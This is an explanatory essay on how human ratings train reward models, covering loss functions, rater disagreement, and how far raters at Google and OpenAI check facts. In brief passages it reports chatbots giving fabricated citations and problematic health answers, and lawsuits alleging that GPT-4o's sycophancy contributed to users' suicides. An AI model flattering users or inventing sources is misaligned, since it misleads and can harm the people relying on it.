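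For regression, suppose the reward model predicts a 3 for both answers and the rater gives A a 4 and B a 3. The same step size moves A's predicted score from 3 to 3.2. On a finer scale she might have given A a 4.1, which would have moved the prediction to 3.22. Regression moves the prediction towards the rater's score, so A's reward goes up as long as she scores A higher than the reward model does. If the model had predicted 4.5, the prediction would fall towards 4.

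All four methods therefore raise the reward of an answer that contains a false claim, and a finer scale changes only the size of the increase. If the rater had caught the claim and marked B "slightly better", the numbers in the first row would apply to B instead.

### When only some raters catch the error

The strength of a preference can make a bigger difference when raters disagree. Suppose 70% of raters miss the false claim and mark A "slightly better", while 30% catch it and mark B "much better". With the plain loss, the reward model fits these ratings best when it predicts that 70% of raters will prefer A, which puts A's score about 0.85 above B's. With the scaled loss, each "much better" counts three times as much as a "slightly better", so B has a weight of 0.9 against 0.7 for A, and the minority's stronger preference puts B ahead. The margin loss still favours A, by about 1.3.

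This works only if the minority's ratings are used to train the reward model. Wang and colleagues collected three to five ratings for most pairs, kept the three closest to one another, and averaged them. If four raters mark A "slightly better" and a fifth catches the false claim and marks B "much better", they would discard the fifth rating as an outlier. If only three people rate the pair and one of them catches the claim, they would discard the whole pair because the ratings are too far apart. With five raters giving these same marks, at least three have to catch the claim for the reward model to learn to prefer B.

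Filtering ratings in this way improved Wang and colleagues' results on RewardBench. Their score fell from 93.7 to 92.7 when they put the pairs with widely spread ratings back into the training data, and to 92.3 when they also used every rating for each pair. Most outliers are probably mistakes, but the filter only compares numbers, so it cannot distinguish a careless rater from the only one who looked up the claim.

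### Comparing the training methods on matched data

Before HelpSteer2-Preference, developers had little evidence on whether comparisons or pointwise scores produce better reward models, because no public dataset had good examples of both for the same answers. Wang and colleagues trained reward models with each method, starting from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and tested them on RewardBench. They also tried training a model by regression on the helpfulness scores first, then on the comparisons.

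| Training method | Starting from the Llama model | Starting from the helpfulness regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on all five attributes | 92.4 | |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 | |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Regression on helpfulness scored 93.0 and the scaled loss 92.7, a difference too small to favour either. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the ratings doesn't matter much, as long as training uses all the information in them, including how strong each preference is. Using both kinds of rating worked better than using either alone, and a further adjustment raised the combined model's score to 94.1. They also trained models to write a justification before naming the better answer, but none of these scored above 90.0.

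The margin loss may have done worse because it penalises some correct predictions. Suppose raters marked one answer "much better" and the reward model puts it ahead by only 1. The order is right, but the margin loss is 2.13, compared with 0.94 for the scaled loss. If the reward model instead puts the wrong answer ahead by 3, the margin loss is 6.00 and the scaled loss is 9.15. The scaled loss therefore gives more weight to pairs that the reward model ranks in the wrong order.

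Wang and colleagues also expect rating errors to do less harm under the scaled loss, because raters make more mistakes when two answers differ only slightly, and slight preferences count least. That seems reasonable for random errors. Scaling helps less when most raters miss a false claim. If answer A contains the claim but is much better organised than B, they may well mark A "much better", and the scaled loss then triples the effect of their mistake.

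Other results on margins are mixed. In *Llama 2*, the small margins raised the reward model's average accuracy from 62.5% to 63.0%, and the large ones to 62.9%. The large margins helped most with "significantly better" pairs and slightly hurt accuracy on the closest ones. They also pushed rewards towards two extremes, which the researchers thought could cause trouble in reinforcement learning. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) agrees that the size of the margin matters, but proposes setting it from the reward model's own confidence, because human ratings of strength are expensive. This would save money, but a careful rater's strong objection would no longer get extra weight. In *Skywork-Reward* (2024), the Bradley-Terry loss performed best overall among the loss functions tested.

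All the differences in Nvidia's table are small, and RewardBench is not a very good test of them. Wang and colleagues used RewardBench scores to choose which saved version of each model to report, so the results are probably somewhat flattering. By 2025, when they released HelpSteer3-Preference, they had stopped using the benchmark for recent reward models. The best models scored above 95%, and the formatting of some maths questions gave away the right answer. RewardBench covers ordinary chat, harder chat, safety, and reasoning in maths and code. A reward model could do well in all four categories without being able to detect one false claim among fifteen in a long answer.

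### What a single number leaves out

Suppose one rater catches the false claim in Answer A and gives the answer 4 out of 5 for helpfulness. Another rater misses the claim but finds the answer a little long, and also gives it a 4. The reward model receives the same number from both, and the raters' different reasons can't be recovered from it. A 100-point slider has the same problem, because an 82 could reflect a deduction for the false claim or for something else.

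A separate correctness score helps only if the developer uses it. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, the model trained on all five attributes scored slightly worse than the one trained on helpfulness alone, so a developer who wanted only the highest score would have discarded the correctness ratings. The five-attribute model also needed an extra step to combine its predictions into one reward. The researchers chose the weights for that step by searching for the combination that did best on RewardBench, so performance on that benchmark determined how much correctness counted.

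Overall preferences cause a similar problem when companies use them to evaluate models. Meta's researchers reviewed raters' comparisons of Llama 2 and ChatGPT on factual questions, and found cases where both models were right and raters preferred Llama 2's answer for its style. They warned that the results on factual questions did not measure how often either model made things up.

### Raters who use the scale differently

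Groups of raters can use the same scale labels very differently. In Wang and colleagues' 2025 dataset, overall preferences for general, science and programming questions mostly fell near "better" for one answer or the other, while those for questions in languages other than English clustered around zero. The researchers suggest two explanations. Scale AI supplied the raters for the first three groups and another firm, Translated, supplied the multilingual ones, so the firms may have trained raters to judge more or less boldly. The multilingual questions may also have been easier, since they came from an older collection of ChatGPT conversations, and answers to easy questions may differ less in quality.

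Neither explanation fits all the data. Scale AI also supplied the raters for the 2024 dataset, where preferences clustered around zero. Preferences on the programming questions did not cluster around zero, even though those questions came from the same older collection as the multilingual ones. A developer who pooled the ratings could not easily tell whether a "slightly better" reflected a small difference or a cautious rater.

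A cluster around zero can form even when no individual rater hedged. Nvidia's raters could not choose zero, but a pair's overall preference was zero when raters disagreed and their average rounded to zero. This happened with 22% of pairs in the 2024 dataset, and Wang and colleagues left them out of training. A pair would be excluded, for example, if two raters marked A "slightly better" and a third, who had spotted a false claim in A, marked B "slightly better". Scores can also cluster elsewhere on a scale, as they did towards 100 when Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rate particular qualities of their favourite model's replies, such as how well written they were.

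Developers often normalise pointwise scores by subtracting each rater's average from her scores and dividing by her standard deviation, a measure of how widely her scores vary. Suppose one rater's scores average 70 with a standard deviation of 5, and another's average 50 with a standard deviation of 20. A 75 from the first and a 70 from the second both become +1, meaning one standard deviation above that rater's average. The developer can then combine their scores without giving extra influence to the rater who uses more of the scale.

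Normalising assumes that the raters saw answers of similar quality. If one rater got mostly bad answers, her low average was correct, and subtracting it makes those answers look ordinary. A rater's average is also unreliable if she has scored only a few answers. In comparisons, a rater's strictness matters less because she applies it to both answers, but she may still favour one position on the screen. Nvidia's 2024 raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, although the second answers may have come from better models more often. Showing the answers in random order, as Meta did in its evaluations, keeps this bias from consistently helping one model.

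Normalising also never changes a rater's ranking of two answers. If the first rater missed the false claim and scored A 75 and B 70, her normalised scores are +1 and 0, and A still ranks higher.

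## Deciding how far raters must check facts

A rater can object to the false claim in Answer A only if she finds it, and how hard she looks depends partly on how much checking her guidelines require. Some guidelines require none. At the other extreme, researchers have had specialists grade every answer.

### From no checking to expert review

The table lists the main duties a guideline writer can choose from, and what each would mean for Answer A.

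| Duty | What the rater does with A's fifteen claims |
|---|---|
| No checking | Takes them as given and judges how useful or well written the answer is |
| Current knowledge | Marks A down for any claim she already knows to be false |
| Quick search | Also looks up claims that seem doubtful, if she has time |
| Research with sources | Looks up every claim that matters and records where she confirmed it |
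| Expert review | Has training in the subject, and judges the claims against what specialists accept |

Lambert's instructions, which dropped truthfulness, required no fact-checking. Raters may also skip it when a guideline lists accuracy as a criterion but doesn't explain how to establish it. Each rater then has to decide how much to check, and a deadline gives her a good reason to do little.

Having raters rely on what they already know adds almost no time to the task, but the result varies with the rater. A pharmacist would spot a wrong dose that a historian would miss, so both can follow the instruction correctly and still give A different scores.

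A quick search lets a rater check claims beyond her own knowledge, but she still has to decide which ones to look up. The wording of the rule also matters, because if it permits searching but doesn't require it, a rater can follow it without ever searching. Nvidia's guideline for HelpSteer3-Preference, for example, permits raters to use a search engine.

If a rater has to record a source for each claim she confirms, a reviewer can later see which claims she checked and whether the sources support them. The lighter duties leave no such record. A rater who must record sources also has to open any source the answer cites. Business Day's *Medical journal sounds warning about reliability of health information from AI chatbots* (2026) describes a study of health answers in which chatbots frequently gave incomplete or invented citations.

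That study is also an example of expert review, although it was meant to measure chatbots, not train them. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller of the Lundquist Institute in California and his colleagues questioned the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Meta AI. Each chatbot answered ten questions in each of five fields (cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance), so the study collected 250 answers. Half of the questions were closed, such as whether red meat causes cancer, and these often had one correct answer that matched the scientific consensus.

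Two experts in each field scored the answers for accuracy and completeness. They called an answer problematic if following it without professional guidance could plausibly lead someone to ineffective treatment or harm. They rated 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic.

Bruce Bassett, a professor of AI at Wits University in Johannesburg, warned in Business Day that those rates might already be out of date, because companies update their chatbots every few months. The method is still a useful model for guideline writers. The experts worked within their own fields and had a definition of a serious error, so they did not each have to decide whether a harmless wrong date counted as one. But a company that rates answers to whatever users ask would need experts in many fields and a way to send each question to the right one.

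### Google's instructions for Bard

The best-documented rule for quick fact-checking comes from Google's instructions for rating Bard, which Bloomberg published alongside Alba's report in July 2023. Raters used six-point guidelines to decide whether an answer was helpful, and also had to make sure it contained no "inaccurate, deceptive, or misleading information". They were to check for misleading content using their "current knowledge or quick web search", and Google told them that assessing helpfulness did not require "a rigorous fact check".

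No rater can verify fifteen claims with a quick search. The instructions make more sense if raters only had to record the errors they happened to find. That rule is workable, but if a rater records no inaccuracy in Answer A, a developer can conclude only that she noticed none.

Raters could rely on what they already knew more for some tasks than for others. One Appen worker had to compare two answers about the latest news on Florida's ban on gender-affirming care, where the right answer could have changed since the worker last read about it. Raters also often had to decide whether an answer contained verifiable evidence. Seeing that an answer cites a source takes a few seconds, but checking whether the cited page supports the claim takes much longer.

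One worked example in Google's guidelines showed raters how to treat an error once they had found it. The sample answer to "Who is Michael Jackson?" dated his film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988. The guidelines described the date as "verifiably incorrect" but minor in the context of the question. This is reasonable for a single answer, since a film date that is five years off will hardly harm someone who wants to know who Jackson was. Nvidia's example about Euro 2024 treats wrong details in much the same way.

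The quick-search rule weakens the ratings by making raters less likely to find an error, and the *Moonwalker* example weakens them further by reducing the penalty for errors they do find. A quick search would have caught the wrong year in that example, but a reward model trained on these ratings would still have learned little from the error, because raters had instructions to treat it as minor.

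Another example was about the evidence a rater could use to determine the right dose of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. A rater can easily find the usual dose by searching, but whether it suits a particular patient depends on things like kidney function and other medicines, which a rater without medical training may not know to consider. Alba's report doesn't mention any requirement that raters check answers to medical questions more strictly than answers about pop stars.

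On some tasks, raters had three minutes to read the prompt and the answer and do any searches. Google's raters had complained about time limits earlier in 2023. According to Search Engine Land, some said they were guessing which of two answers was better, especially on technical subjects, because they had no time for research. One described the problem as "three hours of research to complete a 60-second task".

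Ed Stackhouse, who worked on Google's products through Appen, wrote to Congress in May 2023 that the pace could make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". He also told Alba that "a type of AI" flagged workers for taking their time. Google disputed that raters got automatic flags for exceeding time targets, and said Appen was responsible for performance reviews. Even if Google was right, raters who believed slow work would count against them had a reason to skip the search.

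### Google's reply and its critics

Google said that ratings did not directly change the models' output, and that some of the worried workers may have been rating tone or presentation. It also said that its testing, training and feedback processes emphasised factuality, and that the ratings were "by no means the only way we promote accuracy".

Much of this is sensible. Making a rater look up dates would slow her down without helping her judge whether an answer sounds patronising. Generalists also shouldn't make the final judgment on a drug dose, so a company should have another way of checking doses. The sentence about rigorous fact-checking applied to helpfulness, so other raters may have checked facts thoroughly in a separate task.

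Still, the point about tone doesn't fit everything in the instructions. Someone rating only tone would not need to know what evidence supports a dose of lisinopril or make sure that an answer contained nothing inaccurate. Google said only that *some* workers may have been rating other qualities, so others may well have been rating accuracy under the quick-search rule. In the statement Alba quotes, Google did not name its other methods, so an outsider cannot tell whether they would have caught a wrong dose that a rater let through.

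Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute and a former Google AI ethicist, objected to the treatment of the *Moonwalker* date. She found it troubling that the chatbot was getting "main facts" wrong, however small the inaccuracy seemed. She also thought the approach would make chatbots even more likely to give details that look correct but are not. The film's date is hardly a main fact about Michael Jackson, but her second concern still applies, because a precise year makes an answer look well researched whether or not the year is right.

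Google's guideline and Hanna's objection are partly about different things. The guideline is for judging a single answer, where a wrong film date does the user almost no harm. Hanna is worried about a chatbot that habitually supplies false details. If raters forgive wrong dates in thousands of answers, training will do little to stop the model from producing them, and some of the dates it gets wrong later may matter. A company would have to test how far a habit learned on trivial facts carries over to serious ones.

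Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, asked why a machine that gives the weather forecast in Florida should also advise people on medication doses. She said the workers who had to make it less terrible had "an impossible job". If she is right, requiring generalist raters to check facts more strictly would not help much, because the chatbot would still answer questions on subjects they know nothing about. The company would have to restrict what the chatbot answers or hire people who know the subjects.

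### Specialist questions in 2024 and 2025

Google had specialists, such as GlobalLogic's super raters, but specialists are only useful on questions in their own field. Until December 2024, GlobalLogic's contractors could skip a Gemini prompt if they lacked the expertise to rate it. According to Engadget, Google then told the firm to end this practice. Under the new guidelines, contractors "should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". They had to rate the parts they understood and note that they did not know the field. They could still skip a task if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required a signed consent form to evaluate.

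One contractor objected that skipping was surely meant to give the task to someone better. Skipping improved the ratings if a specialist then picked up the task, but if one contractor after another skipped it, Google got no ratings at all on some of its hardest questions. A company that wants to know how its chatbot handles medicine can't let every rater avoid the subject, so there was a case for changing the rule.

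A Google spokesperson told Engadget that the new wording should not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because contractors were rating only the parts they understood. Rating only part of an answer works if each quality has its own score. A rater who can judge the layout of Answer A but not the medicine can then give it a 5 for formatting and leave correctness blank.

It works badly if she also has to choose an overall winner, because she can judge little except the layout and so picks A. Her note could prevent this, but only if somebody reads it and either discounts her rating or has a specialist replace it. In its statement to Engadget, Google did not explain what it does with such notes. LAION avoided the problem by telling volunteers to skip replies they could not judge, but this left some replies without a rating.

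According to the Guardian article that Casilli reposted, thousands of raters were working on Google's AI by September 2025, in fields as varied as medicine, architecture and astrophysics. Their job included correcting mistakes and steering chatbots away from harmful output. This went well beyond style and formatting, so the quality of the corrections depended on what the raters knew or had time to look up. The article also links their workload to the pace of releases, because each new model comes with a promise of higher accuracy and raters have to work hard to check its responses.

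### Project Lily

OpenAI was still asking raters to do little fact-checking in September 2026, at least on Project Lily. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of Cox's report, Lily's contractors do not grade factual accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes. However, Cox quotes an instruction guide that says an excellent response should "provide helpful and accurate assistance". A contractor could follow both instructions by treating accuracy as part of an ideal response but marking an answer down only for errors she finds obvious.

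Raters won't all find the same errors obvious. In one example from Alba's report, a user asked Bard for words made from the letters k, e, g, a, o, g and w. Its 43 suggestions were "wagon" followed by "WOKE" 42 times. Any rater would notice the repetition, but fewer would notice that "wagon" is also wrong because the user had no letter n, even though checking this takes no outside knowledge. To catch a wrong dose in Answer A, the contractor would need outside knowledge as well as attention.

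Lily's contractors can judge most of what they look for without research. They check whether ChatGPT answered the question, and whether it was flattering or patronising or used too many emojis. They also object when it claims personal experience. According to Tom's Hardware, ChatGPT may write "I found some information" but not "as a chef, I like to...". Claiming to be a chef is also a factual error, one that every contractor can recognise without a search.

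OpenAI has serious reasons to spend its contractors' time on ChatGPT's manner. Cox noted that several lawsuits allege that the sycophancy of an earlier model, GPT-4o, contributed to users' suicides. A flattering answer can do harm even if every claim in it is true, and fact-checking would not catch that.

The summary of a user's earlier requests can also help contractors judge accuracy. It sometimes includes where the user lives, and a statement about tenants' rights may be true in one state and false in another. But a contractor who doesn't know the local law would still have to look it up.

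OpenAI bans its contractors from using AI for the work, and some have lost their jobs over the ban. The version of the rule that Cox quotes is for contractors who review other contractors' work, and it mentions Grammarly and AI translation. The ban makes it harder to define a quick search, because search engines now often show an AI-written summary above their results, and a contractor who uses one to check a date has arguably used AI. A guideline that allows searching should therefore state whether raters may rely on these summaries or have to open a source.

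The reviewers also treat very fast work as a possible sign of AI use, which gives contractors a reason not to rush. Stackhouse said that Google's raters in 2023, by contrast, were under pressure to work quickly.

### Choosing a duty

Longer checks cost more mainly because they take more of a rater's time. The table shows the pay for different amounts of time at $14 an hour, the lowest rate Alba reported for Bard's raters. The last column shows the pay for a million comparisons, roughly the number Meta collected for Llama 2. The figures leave out the contracting firm's fee and the cost of training and supervising raters.

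| Time per comparison | Pay per comparison | Pay for a million comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $0.23 | $233,000 |
| 3 minutes | $0.70 | $700,000 |
| 30 minutes | $7.00 | $7 million |
| 3 hours | $42.00 | $42 million |

Specialists would cost more. GlobalLogic's directly hired super raters earned $28 to $32 an hour, so 30 minutes of their time would cost $14 to $16. A large company might be able to afford all of this, but the work would also take a long time. A million three-hour comparisons would take 1,500 people about a year of full-time work. Meta collected its comparisons in weekly batches as its chatbot improved. If rating had been much slower, it would have been training on judgments of answers from models it had already replaced.

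One three-hour comparison costs a company as much as 60 three-minute ones. The 60 short comparisons are far more useful for learning which tone people prefer, because tastes differ. But one rater who looks up a dose is more useful for finding out whether it is correct than 60 who don't. It therefore makes sense to keep most comparisons short, as long as nobody treats them as evidence that the doses are correct.

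To decide which answers deserve a longer check, a guideline writer can compare the cost of the check with the loss it is likely to prevent. The longer check is worth doing if

p × d × L > c

A longer check is worthwhile if p × d × L > c, where p is the probability that the answer contains a serious error, d is the increase in the chance of finding it, L is the loss if nobody finds it, and c is the extra cost of the check. Suppose 5% of answers about doses contain a dangerous error, and spending 30 minutes instead of 3 raises the chance of finding it from 30% to 80%. At $14 an hour, the extra 27 minutes cost $6.30, so the longer check is worthwhile if a missed error costs more than 6.30 / (0.05 × 0.5) = $252. A dangerous dose could easily cost more than that, but a wrong film date almost never would.

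The loss is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. If the model produced an answer only for raters to judge, no patient will act on it. The harm comes later, through what the model learns, and one rating among a million has little influence on that. But ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, according to Cox, so even a slight tendency to get doses wrong could affect many people.

Since nobody can calculate the loss for each answer, a guideline writer might require stricter fact-checking for certain subjects. OpenAI's list of high-stakes fields for the InstructGPT evaluations, which included medicine and law, would be a reasonable start. A list of subjects would not cover a wrong dose of malaria tablets in an answer about what to pack for a trip, so the guideline could also name kinds of claim that always need a source, such as doses and legal deadlines.

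Raters could also refer claims they cannot judge to a specialist. Lily's contractors already have to escalate tasks that raise safety concerns or contain personal information. If they could do the same with doubtful medical claims, OpenAI would need to pay a specialist only for those. But this works only if the contractor realises that she can't judge the claim, and a wrong dose may look plausible to her.

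Asking raters to do only light fact-checking is easier to defend if somebody else checks the facts. Tom's Hardware infers from Lily's narrow duties that OpenAI probably has at least one other team doing separate evaluations. That is plausible, but contractors would have the same duties if OpenAI relied on automated tests, or if nobody checked the answers at all.

Google was more specific in December 2024, when it pointed Engadget to FACTS Grounding, a benchmark it had released that week. The benchmark tests whether answers are accurate "with respect to given inputs" and detailed enough to satisfy the user, so a model can do well by sticking closely to the material it receives. Someone who asks who Michael Jackson is, or how much lisinopril to take, usually supplies no such material. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the model will get the film date or the dose right. A guideline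 writer would need to know two things before relying on another team or test to catch these errors: that it covers such questions, and that somebody acts on the results before the company trains on the ratings.

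## What a quick check catches and what it misses

A quick check has five steps. The rater has to notice that a sentence makes a checkable claim, choose which claims to look up, search, read the results, and decide whether the claim is true. She has to get all five steps right to catch the false claim in Answer A.

### Noticing and choosing claims

Some sentences sound factual but give a rater nothing to look up. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, split 170 chatbot answers about rumours on Japanese social media into 1,913 claims and had professional annotators judge each one. They found 9% impossible to verify. One example in the annotators' guidelines is the claim that the Japanese government spends a large amount on scholarships for foreign students, which nobody can check unless the answer gives a figure instead of "large".

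Raters are more likely to miss an error when the claim looks ordinary. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a check of 50 chatbot responses. Twelve contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. Twelve responses are too few to estimate an error rate, but most of the errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers and invented book titles by real authors. Two users picked the answer with the most mistakes. One user did catch the chatbot inventing things, but that user was an expert in Italian comics and was deliberately testing it.

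A rater who can check only a few claims might start with those that answer the question directly, since an error there matters most. In Niwa and colleagues' data, only a quarter of claims answered the question directly. Among claims that the annotators could settle, about 22% were false, whether they answered the question directly or added supporting detail. Supporting claims were far more numerous, so a rater who checked only the direct answers would have missed 172 of the 250 false claims. The answers came from models released in 2023 and 2024, so the 22% is not a current error rate.

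How much people check also depends on the person. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer that was wrong about half the time. Participants could search as much as they liked, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened. Eighty-two participants visited websites other than AI tools for every question, and 63 never visited any. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to visit these sites, but whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference. Raters who are equally free to search could therefore check very different amounts, and they may not check more when an answer is wrong.

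People's own accounts suggest more checking than this. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68% of chatbot users reported that they always verify factual content, and 51.6% that they always verify numbers. These users were a different group from the one described above, but a company would still do better to record its raters' searches than to ask about them.

### Searching

Searching online can make people more likely to believe something false. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments that tested this. People in the United States judged popular news articles, and the correct answer was the most common verdict among six professional fact-checkers. The table shows how much searching raised the share of people who rated a false or misleading article as true.

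| Experiment | Comparison | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate groups, one encouraged to search, within 48 hours of publication | 5.7 |
| 2 | The same people before and after searching, within 48 hours | 7.1 |
| 3 | As in experiment 2, but three to six months after publication | 6.6 |
| 4 | As in experiment 2, with articles about COVID-19, within 72 hours | 6.7 |
| 5 | Separate groups, one required to search, with searches recorded | 10.7 |

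In the second experiment, 17.6% of participants who had correctly rated an article false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated it true changed to false.

The recorded searches suggest that people's choice of search terms was one reason. When people typed in a false article's headline or web address, 77% of their searches returned at least one unreliable news site in the top ten results, compared with 21% of other searches. One article warned of an "engineered famine". Searches that included "engineered" before "famine" returned an unreliable site 63% of the time, while searches for "famine" without it never did. Reliable outlets had no reason to use the phrase, so searching for it led people to sites that repeated the story.

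A rater who pastes a sentence from Answer A into a search engine makes a similar mistake. If the sentence contains a popular error, she is likely to find pages that repeat it. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* calls some of the false figures in its sample "zombie statistics" and notes that even reputable sources such as Encyclopaedia Britannica sometimes repeat them. Searching for "usual starting dose of lisinopril" is safer than searching for the dose in the answer, because it doesn't favour any particular number.

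Aslett and colleagues also found a benefit to searching. It made people more likely to believe true articles, by 15 points in the fifth experiment. People whose results came only from very reliable sites were no more likely to believe a false article than people who had not searched, although this comparison can't show that the quality of the results made the difference. In another study, *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, internet searches lowered 104 people's average credibility rating for the content of misleading videos from 2.2 to 1.9. Raters also mostly check different material. People have reasons to promote a false political story online, but few would promote a wrong dose of lisinopril, so a search for the dose is more likely to lead to a reliable page.

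### Reading the results and deciding

People often misjudge claims even when they have the right pages to check them against. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. The claims were harder than most because other crowdworkers had written them from Wikipedia articles to fool people. Participants saw each claim on its own, with ten Wikipedia passages, with an explanation from ChatGPT, or with some combination of these.

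| What participants saw | Correct verdicts | Minutes per claim | Correct verdicts when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 59% | | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 73% | 2.53 | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 1.01 | 35% |

Participants who had the passages got more than a quarter of their verdicts wrong. Guessing would get half wrong, so the passages helped. They contained all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims, so missing evidence explains only some of the errors.

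ChatGPT's explanations saved time and were about as useful overall, because they reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims. When the explanations were wrong, participants who read them did worse than participants who had no help. The explanations came from GPT-3.5 in the summer of 2023, and a current model would probably get more of these claims right. But its wrong explanations could still mislead a rater, especially if it makes the same mistake as the model she is rating.

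Deciding is hardest when a search finds nothing conclusive. One participant in Si and colleagues' study, judging the false claim that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times, reported finding a couple of tours but nothing about eleven, and then marked the claim true. The professional annotators in Niwa and colleagues' study also had this problem. They could not find evidence either way for 29% of the claims, although they had an average of more than nine candidate pages per claim. The researchers had restricted the pages to approved websites and left out PDFs, so a wider search would have settled some of these claims.

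A rating guideline should state what to do with a claim that a rater can't confirm. If she assumes such claims are true, she won't penalise invented details, but if she assumes they are false, she will penalise correct information that is obscure. Recording the claim as unconfirmed avoids both mistakes, but somebody still has to decide how it affects the score.

Two people can also read the same results differently. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two annotators judged whether up to ten web search results supported each claim, without using their own knowledge or searching further. They agreed on about 78% of the claims. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.50, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

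More searching doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who visited more websites were no more accurate. The researchers think participants took the chatbot's answer as their starting point and treated one agreeing source as enough. *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025) also reports no evidence that more checking led to more correct answers, particularly on the harder tasks. In both studies, people chose how much to check, so they may have checked more when they were already struggling, which would hide some of the benefit of checking.

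Yazan and colleagues found that people who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, and they suggest consulting such tools as an alternative way to verify answers. But the same person was no more accurate on questions where they consulted more AI tools than usual. People who seek out several AI tools may be better at this kind of task.

### Which errors get through

The table sorts errors by whether a generalist is likely to catch them in a quick check. Raters are likely to catch the first three classes if they look at the claim, and likely to miss the other five.

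| Class of error | Example | Why it is easy or hard to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction within the answer | An answer calls a claim false, then gives facts that confirm it | Needs no outside knowledge |
| Mistake about a widely known fact | An answer tells a resident of Japan that calling an ambulance there normally costs money | She probably knows that it is free |
| Wrong date with a clear top result | *Moonwalker* came out in 1983 | One search gives 1988 |
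| Plausible specialist claim | Asian elephants were the first animals other than primates to recognise themselves in a mirror | Many pages repeat it, but bottlenose dolphins were first |
| Invented or misused citation | An answer cites a real journal article for a dose that the article never mentions | She has to open the article and find the passage |
| Outdated rule | An answer gives last year's tax allowance | Old pages still support it |
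| True statements that mislead together | A user on warfarin asks about ibuprofen, and the answer says that it needs no prescription and that millions of people take it | Each statement passes, but the combination raises the risk of bleeding |
| Omission | An answer about lisinopril doesn't warn a pregnant user against taking it | No claim in the answer is false |

Si and colleagues' study provides evidence for the first class. Of the participants who reached the right verdict despite a wrong explanation from ChatGPT, 40.7% had relied on a contradiction in the explanation. One claim was that Charles Evans Hughes, a former Chief Justice of the United States, died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called this false, then stated that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. A participant noticed that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim.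 Contradictory statements several paragraphs apart would be harder to spot.

The mirror question is one of the six in Yazan and colleagues' experiment. The dolphin study appeared in 2001 and the elephant study in 2006, but the elephant study became better known, and several sources call it the first. The researchers had planned to take all their questions from a public collection of questions that two chatbots had both answered badly. Newer models could answer most of those, so the researchers wrote five of the six themselves, choosing subjects where sources conflict or a detail in the wording matters. This suggests that, as models improve, a larger share of the remaining errors may be ones a quick search can't settle.

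Invented citations should be easy to catch, because a rater can search for the title. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal work, notes that a reviewer can check a fabricated or misquoted case against a legal database. But people rarely follow the links chatbots give them. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, only 1% of visits to websites other than AI tools came through those links, even though the researchers had made sure all the links in the initial answers worked. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues found that chatbot users consider sources very important but find it an effort to check them.

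Misused citations are harder to catch, because the source exists and may be about the right subject. Reviewers can also disagree about how far an answer may go beyond its source. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that a human annotator considered supported. The researchers attributed this to the model applying a stricter rule against overstatement to borderline cases. A guideline could reduce such disagreements by giving an example of an acceptable paraphrase and one that goes too far.

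Outdated information can lead a rater to accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. In Niwa and colleagues' study, 46% of the questions had answers that could change over time, so the researchers gave every claim a reference date. Yazan and colleagues asked which country has the most forest per person. Suriname was correct during the experiment, but their source later put Guyana first. After that change, a rater using an old page would still accept Suriname, and a rater checking an old answer against a new page might reject it even though it was right when written. Guidelines should therefore tell raters which date to judge by, and raters need to look for the date on the page they use.

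Checking statements one by one doesn't reveal when true statements mislead together. Each statement in the answer about ibuprofen and warfarin is true, so a rater may trust the answer more as she checks more of it. She has to work out what a user would conclude from the whole answer and check that conclusion.

According to *From Process to Evidence*, omissions are hard to catch because nothing in a document points to what is absent, so a reviewer can find a missing legal authority only by redoing the research. A test of AI reviewers supports this. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. Together, the systems caught 93, and all seven that they missed were deletions of information.

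People may not have the same weakness. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages with planted errors. Even in their own field, the physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the objective errors, and they caught roughly the same share of the omissions. Knowing what a message to a patient should contain probably helped them notice what was missing. A generalist rater often lacks that knowledge and so may miss more omissions.

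### Checking two claims out of fifteen

Even an error that is easy to look up will survive if the rater never looks it up. Suppose she has the three minutes that some of Google's Bard raters had, and spends one of them reading. If each check takes a minute, she can check two of Answer A's fifteen claims. If she picks them at random, and a search exposes a false claim 80% of the time, her chance of catching the one error is

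2/15 × 0.8 = 0.107, or about 11%

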